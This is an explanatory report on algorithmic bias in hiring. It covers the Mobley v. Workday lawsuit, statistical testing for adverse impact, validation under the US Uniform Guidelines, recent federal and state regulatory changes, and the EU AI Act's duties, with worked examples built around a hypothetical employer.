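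These allegations concern different faults. If the software learned from biased employers, the problem is in the labels, and more records wouldn't remove it. "Flawed training data" could mean the same thing, or that older or Black applicants were missing. The plaintiffs may never have to specify the fault, because they can prove disparate impact without explaining why the model behaves as it does.

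On 16 May 2025, Judge Rita Lin preliminarily certified the age claim as a collective action, which people must opt into. Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* describes the group Mobley proposed as everyone aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations". The judge reasoned that Workday's alleged use of AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants amounted to a unified policy. Workday told the court that its customers rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its system during the period, according to the law blog Labor and Employment Law Insights. That figure shows how widely employers use the system, but not how many of the rejections involved AI.

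The preliminary ruling let Mobley notify other applicants. It wasn't a finding of discrimination, and Workday could challenge the group again after the two sides exchanged evidence. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the EEOC had backed Mobley earlier in the case, but that in April 2025 President Trump ordered it and the Justice Department to stop enforcing the law through disparate-impact claims. The order didn't end private lawsuits like this one.

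In January 2026, Workday argued that the federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view, HR Dive reports, but the California district court hearing the case had decided the opposite in 2017. Judge Lin let the age claim continue in an order of 6 March. The employment lawyer Heather Bussing thought press coverage had exaggerated the order, whose effect she sums up as "not much, carry on" (*What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*). In June, the judge also refused to dismiss claims under California law, because Workday has its headquarters in the state (Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*).

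Law360 reports that Workday doesn't have to hand over its bias-testing data, because a judge found that attorney-client privilege protects it. Those tests are probably the most direct evidence of whether the software's features treat groups differently. The plaintiffs must now look for evidence in other records.

Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* that by September 2026 the plaintiffs were asking to sue as classes covering race, sex and disability as well as age. They argue that they can sue together because applicants to many employers faced the same screening system, an idea Judge Lin provisionally accepted in 2025.

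Workday answered on 10 November with two filings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). One opposes the classes, and the other asks the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. The court hasn't yet ruled on Workday's argument, which is described below.

Workday says it made none of the hiring decisions and that the case involves three separate features. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday also says that two companies built these features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.

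If that is right, evidence that one feature was trained on unrepresentative records would prove nothing about a feature trained on other records. Customers' settings would also make it harder to attribute a particular rejection to the training data. This is a reasonable argument against treating all the applicants alike, but it isn't evidence that any of the data sets was representative or any of the labels sound.

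Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data Workday disclosed contain no ages, and that the expert declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections. This leaves a serious gap in the plaintiffs' evidence for the age claim, but it doesn't show that older and younger applicants did equally well. An expert might estimate ages from graduation dates where the records include them, though errors in those estimates could hide part of any difference between age groups, as happens with ethnic groups when vendors guess ethnicity from names.

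Workday says that for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It also says the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or no response, from the 112 employers that had turned on a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because employers rejected most of the people who join such a lawsuit. Suppose that employers interview 25% of younger applicants with or without the software, but that the software cuts the share of applicants over 40 whom they interview from 20% to 10%. Someone who got no interviews would still report the same experience with employers that use the software and those that don't. To find the effect, the plaintiffs would need selection rates by age for all applicants, with the features on and off. Even then, a clear effect would show that the software caused a disparity,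 but not whether the sample, the labels or the objective caused it.

The plaintiffs' lawyers didn't immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment on the filings. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

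## Which other requirements catch what a data rule misses?

The plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* don't have selection rates by age, and without those rates nobody can tell how the software treats older applicants. Representative data are most useful for comparing these rates across groups, because a developer needs enough test records from each group to detect adverse impact.

Counting passes also avoids the problem of biased labels. Marlow can run 1,000 old applications through its screener and compare the pass rates of men and women without knowing whether any of them would have been good at the job. The applications have to include some from people its recruiters rejected, because applications from employees alone would show only how the screener treats people like those Marlow already hired.

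### How large must a test file be?

Suppose the screener would pass a share p of all male applicants and a share q of all female applicants. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level, Marlow needs roughly

people per group = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

With pass rates of 60% and 43%, that is 7.84 × (.240 + .245) ÷ .0289, or 132 men and 132 women.

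| Men passed | Women passed | Adverse impact ratio | Test records needed from each sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 43% | .72 | 132 |
| 60% | 48% | .80 | 267 |
| 10% | 7.2% | .72 | 1,568 |

An employer that passes only a tenth of men needs about twelve times as many records to notice the same ratio of .72.

A test file doesn't have to match the applicant pool's proportions. If a minority made up 10% of applicants and the pass rates were again 60% and 43%, a proportional file would need about 740 records, 74 of them from the minority. A balanced file would need only 264, provided the people in it were typical of their group's applicants.

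Small subgroups are much harder to test. A proportional file of 10,000 Marlow records includes about 150 minority women over 50, and a test set made from a fifth of the file would include only about 30 of them. If the screener passes 43% of those 30, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 61%. If everyone else passes at a rate of 60%, the ratio between the two rates could be anywhere from .42 to 1.01. Marlow would therefore learn almost nothing about how its screener treats these women, even though the file is perfectly representative.

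### Outcome tests and proof of job-relatedness

Under the US Uniform Guidelines of 1978, as published by the EEOC, a selection procedure whose outcomes show an adverse impact counts as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, which means showing with evidence that it relates to the job.

The Guidelines accept three kinds of evidence. Marlow could show that its scores correlate with how many calls people later resolve. It could make the test a sample of the work, such as a simulated call from an angry customer. Or it could show that the screener measures a trait, such as patience, that matters for the job.

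A validated procedure may still have a less discriminatory alternative. According to the text FindLaw reproduces, an employer choosing between "substantially equally valid" procedures should use the one with less adverse impact. When validating a procedure, the employer should also look for other ways of using it, which could include a lower cut-off.

These requirements can reach faults that a rule about training data can't:

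| Fault in Marlow's screener | Representative training data | Selection-rate test | Validation against calls resolved | Search for alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample: few records of women | Can correct it | May show a gap | Can find it, if Marlow compares the sexes | Could try more records |
| Label: recruiters' prejudices | No effect | May show a gap | Can find it, if Marlow compares the sexes | Could try another label |
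| Target: length of stay instead of good work | No effect | May show a gap | Can show that scores predict performance badly | Could try another target |
| Objective: no limit on group differences | No effect | May show a gap | No effect | Could try a penalty |
| Cut-off: higher than the job needs | No effect | May show a gap | Can show that people just below it do well, if Marlow hires some | Could try a lower one |

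A selection-rate test can help catch any of the five faults, but, as with New York's published audits, a low ratio doesn't identify the cause. The test can also miss a fault, as it would in version B of the screener, which underpredicted women's performance but passed men and women at the same rate.

Validation is only as good as the measure of performance. Suppose half of Marlow's agents are women, men and women perform equally well, and supervisors take seven points off every woman's rating. Performance has a standard deviation of 10 points within each sex. One screener ignores sex, and its predictions correlate .50 with performance. Another makes the same predictions but subtracts seven points from each woman's predicted score.

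| | Correlation with supervisors' ratings | Correlation with true performance |
|---|---|---|
| Screener that ignores sex | .47 | .50 |
| Screener that takes seven points off women | .58 | .41 |

If Marlow validated both screeners against the ratings, it would choose the discriminatory one, which is also worse at predicting who will do the job well. Under the Guidelines, employers should check performance measures for factors that unfairly alter a group's scores, but Marlow could not detect such factors from the correlation alone.

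Machine learning makes it easier to search for alternatives, because a developer can train hundreds of versions of a model in the time it once took to design a new test. In the HireVue study, a mild penalty for group differences narrowed the Black–White gap and barely lowered validity. An employer could reasonably call the models with and without the penalty substantially equally valid. But if Marlow trained 200 versions and kept the one with the best ratio, part of that version's advantage would be luck, so Marlow would need to check the ratio again on fresh records.

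### The Guidelines since 2025

Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing the law on disparate impact. President Trump's April 2025 order applies to all of them, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025). Chuang's *The End of Disparate Impact?*, written for an advocacy group that opposes the doctrine, reports that the EEOC then announced that by 30 September 2025 it would close every pending charge based solely on disparate impact.

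In its June 2026 opinion, the Justice Department went further and attacked the Guidelines themselves. Its Office of Legal Counsel argues that nearly every hiring practice has an adverse impact on some group, so employers who fear liability will start making decisions by race. The office also objects to the cost of validation, counting 34 "essential" items of documentation for a study that correlates scores with performance. It would consider cost when judging whether a complainant's alternative is equally effective, and the complainant would lose if the alternative's cost or effectiveness were reasonably debatable. Under that standard, the small loss of validity in the HireVue study might be enough to defeat a claim.

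The opinion does not address age discrimination. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former agency leaders have disputed the rest of it, arguing that the Supreme Court has long treated the bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact as compatible. They also criticise the opinion for relying heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.

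The federal government has already dropped the Guidelines for its own hiring. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that this change took effect on 31 July 2026 and that the EEOC's version, which covers private employers, remained valid. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected that a final rule rescinding its version would be issued in November 2026 and take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* says the EEOC has sent the rescission to the White House for review, but the agency doesn't seem to have published a final rule by early December.

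Losing the record-keeping rules could matter more than losing the four-fifths rule, because an employer can calculate an adverse impact ratio without official guidance but needs to know which group each person belongs to. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, notes that the Guidelines require employers to keep the demographic data needed to assess disparate impact. Seyfarth describes a second EEOC initiative on the Guidelines, which concerns these provisions.

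Employment lawyers explain in the Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) that rescinding the guidelines wouldn't end disparate-impact liability, because only Congress or the Supreme Court could do that. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), former EEOC chair Burrows calls disparate-impact law one of the few existing tools for holding automated hiring systems to account. Burrows thinks the law's central question still fits any screening device: "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

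That question covers the label and the target, which a rule about data barely addresses. But individual applicants can't easily answer it, because they don't see the scores or the performance records. They now have to pay for the statistics and experts that an agency might once have supplied.

### State rules on AI in hiring

Several states have passed their own rules, most of which concern what a hiring model does rather than who is in its training data.

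| State | Standing in December 2026 | Main provisions on hiring models |
|---|---|---|
| California | In force since October 2025 | Bars automated systems that discriminate, including by adverse impact without a business justification. Employers must keep the systems' data for four years |
| Illinois | In force since January 2026 | Bars employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, or using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group |
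| Connecticut | Partly in force since October 2026 | Employers can't defend a discrimination claim by pointing to their use of automated technology |
| Colorado | 2024 act replaced in May 2026 | The 2024 act would have required reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination |

California and Connecticut give employers a reason to test their hiring software for bias. In California, a court may consider whether an employer tested its system, how good and how recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. Connecticut's human rights commission may also consider such testing, but testing doesn't guarantee protection (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). Fuller duties to tell applicants about the software start in Connecticut in October 2027.

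Illinois bans some uses of zip codes in hiring. If Marlow's model gave lower scores to people from certain zip codes because few of them had passed before, that could break the law even if the training data matched Marlow's applicants. But the ban doesn't cover the names of schools, and the model could pick up similar information from those.

Colorado's legislature postponed its 2024 act until 30 June 2026 and then replaced it in May, so the original duties never applied. Mills says the law still requires reasonable care, but may be describing the old act, because the article also gives that act's original start date of February 2026.

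Employers often buy their screening tools, so it matters whether these rules also bind vendors. In 2024 the court in *Mobley v. Workday* let the plaintiff argue that Workday acted as its customers' agent. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) recounts the court's example of a vendor that secretly programs its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers wouldn't know the tool was doing this, so nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination unless the vendor could be treated as an agent.

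### The AI Act's other duties

The AI Act imposes several duties that don't depend on the make-up of the data. Like Article 10, they will apply to hiring systems from December 2027.

Article 9 requires providers to identify foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, and to reduce those they can through better design. This duty could cover the choice of target and objective. For instance, Marlow would have to consider how predicting length of stay would affect older applicants, and whether resolved calls would be a safer target. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance.

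Article 9's weakness is that the provider chooses those thresholds and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Marlow could set its minimum adverse impact ratio at .60, and nothing in the article rules that out as too low. Equality law might, but only after someone had brought a claim.

Once the system is in use, the provider must collect and analyse data on its performance. The employer must also monitor the system and make sure that any input data the employer controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. Monitoring is the duty most likely to catch a bad cut-off. Suppose Marlow tests its screener with a cut-off of 70 and finds a ratio of .82. A manager then raises the cut-off to 80 because the company has fewer vacancies, and the ratio falls to .63. The training data and the model haven't changed, so Marlow would find the problem only by checking figures from actual use.

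### Can human reviewers correct a screener?

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them and disregard or reverse their output. It also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

A reviewer can't help applicants whose files they never see. If Marlow's recruiters read only the résumés that score at least 70, they can reject more people but can't reconsider a good applicant who scored 68.

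Suppose the recruiters read the rejected résumés too. The screener has passed 60 of 100 men and 43 of 100 women. If the recruiters reverse 10% of the rejections in each group, 64 men and about 49 women get interviews, a ratio of .76. To reach .80, they would have to reverse 20%. Marlow gets 5,000 applications a year, half of them from women, so the recruiters would have to read 2,425 rejected résumés and overrule the software about 485 times. Reviewers who mostly trust the score are unlikely to overrule it that often.

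Overruling the model helps only if the reviewers judge better than it does. If Marlow's reviewers are the recruiters who passed 50% of men and 30% of equally good women, their corrections could widen the gap. A company would have to record reversals by group, along with hires' later performance, to find out whether the reviewers were improving its decisions.

### Which corrections are lawful?

A US employer that finds a gap can't close it by adjusting test scores by race or sex. The 1991 law that bans this also forbids employers to use different cut-offs or "otherwise alter the results of" employment-related tests on these grounds, so Marlow can't pass men at 70 and women at 65.

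The ban's scope is less clear. In *80 Op. Att'y Gen. 264* (1992), the Wisconsin Attorney General had to interpret "adjust", "cutoff" and "results" to decide whether the state could keep a procedure for referring additional candidates. A hiring model raises similar questions. A penalty for group differences changes the formula before anyone has a score, so there is no earlier result to alter. But a critic could answer that the developers chose the penalty to change the results by race.

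*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) is the main Supreme Court case on the timing of such changes. New Haven gave firefighters a promotion exam, and white candidates did better than others. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact claim. The Court held that this was disparate treatment because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" for believing it would lose such a claim. The majority also wrote that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to give people of all races a fair opportunity.

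By this reasoning, Marlow is in a stronger legal position if it compares several screeners on old records and picks one before applications open. If it scores this year's applicants and then switches models because it dislikes the racial mix, its case looks much more like New Haven's.

Salem, Desai and Gupta (2022), in *Don't let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back*, argue that the law leaves room for screening methods that take bias into account. They build on banding, in which an employer treats scores as tied when the difference between them is too small to be meaningful. If Marlow's scores have a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of .80, the margin of error for the difference between two people is

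1.96 × 10 × √(2 × (1 − .80)) = 12.4 points

With a top score of 90, everyone who scored 78 or more would be in the same band, and Marlow could choose among them by lottery or by experience.

Salem and colleagues also discuss a model in which scores are comparable within a group but not necessarily between groups. A white man who scores 90 ranks above a white man who scores 83, but perhaps not above a Latina who scores 85. They concede that this is crude because it treats all members of a group as if they faced the same bias. It also requires knowing each applicant's group, so it is harder to defend than a band that applies to everyone the same way.

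The Justice Department now takes a much stricter view of design-stage changes as well. Its Office of Legal Counsel writes that even a facially neutral change is intentional discrimination if it is made to alter the racial balance. If courts accepted this view, Marlow's reason for choosing a model would matter as much as the timing. Replacing recruiters' decisions with resolved calls would still be fairly safe, because Marlow would want a more accurate label regardless of its effect on the groups' pass rates. A penalty added only to bring the groups' scores closer together would be much riskier.

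Employers have also lost some protection for voluntary programmes. On 30 June 2026 the EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, and Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that employers can no longer use good-faith reliance on those guidelines as a defence. J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court decisions allowing some voluntary plans still stand.

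EU law leaves more room for positive action, meaning measures that favour a disadvantaged group to bring about equality in practice. Member states may allow such measures, but EU law doesn't oblige employers to take them. The Court of Justice has set limits, mostly in cases about women in public employment. In *Kalanke* (1995) it rejected a rule that automatically preferred women to equally qualified men. In *Marschall* (1997) it accepted a similar preference because the employer still had to consider each candidate individually. In *Abrahamsson* (2000) it ruled out preferring a less qualified candidate under a Swedish scheme for professorships.

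*Badeck* (2000) is the case closest to résumé screening. The Court accepted a German rule that guaranteed interviews to qualified women in fields where women were under-represented. If national law allowed it, Marlow might therefore be able to interview every woman who met the stated requirements for a job where it employed few women. An automatic bonus for women in the final hiring score would be much harder to defend, since it could put a weaker candidate ahead of a stronger one.

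### Have these rules changed who gets hired?

No evidence has turned up that any of these rules changed hiring outcomes for applicants screened by software. The audits published under New York City's Local Law 144 report selection rates, but they don't compare hiring before and after the law. The AI Act's duties haven't started, and Connecticut's rule is two months old.

Federal enforcement offers little evidence either. Seyfarth reports that even before the 2025 order, the EEOC had never brought its own lawsuit over an employer's use of AI. It did sue the tutoring company iTutorGroup in 2022 over software that rejected older applicants, but a person had written that age limit into the program. According to the Daily Report, the agencies won large settlements under the Guidelines over the years. Those settlements show that the rules cost some employers money, but not that applicants' chances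 changed.

A first test might compare adverse impact ratios at employers in Illinois with those at similar employers in Indiana, before and after January 2026. If the average ratio rose from .72 to .79 in Illinois and from .72 to .75 in Indiana, the law's estimated effect would be .04. Researchers would also need to know how the new hires performed, because an employer can raise its ratio by choosing more carefully or by choosing at random.
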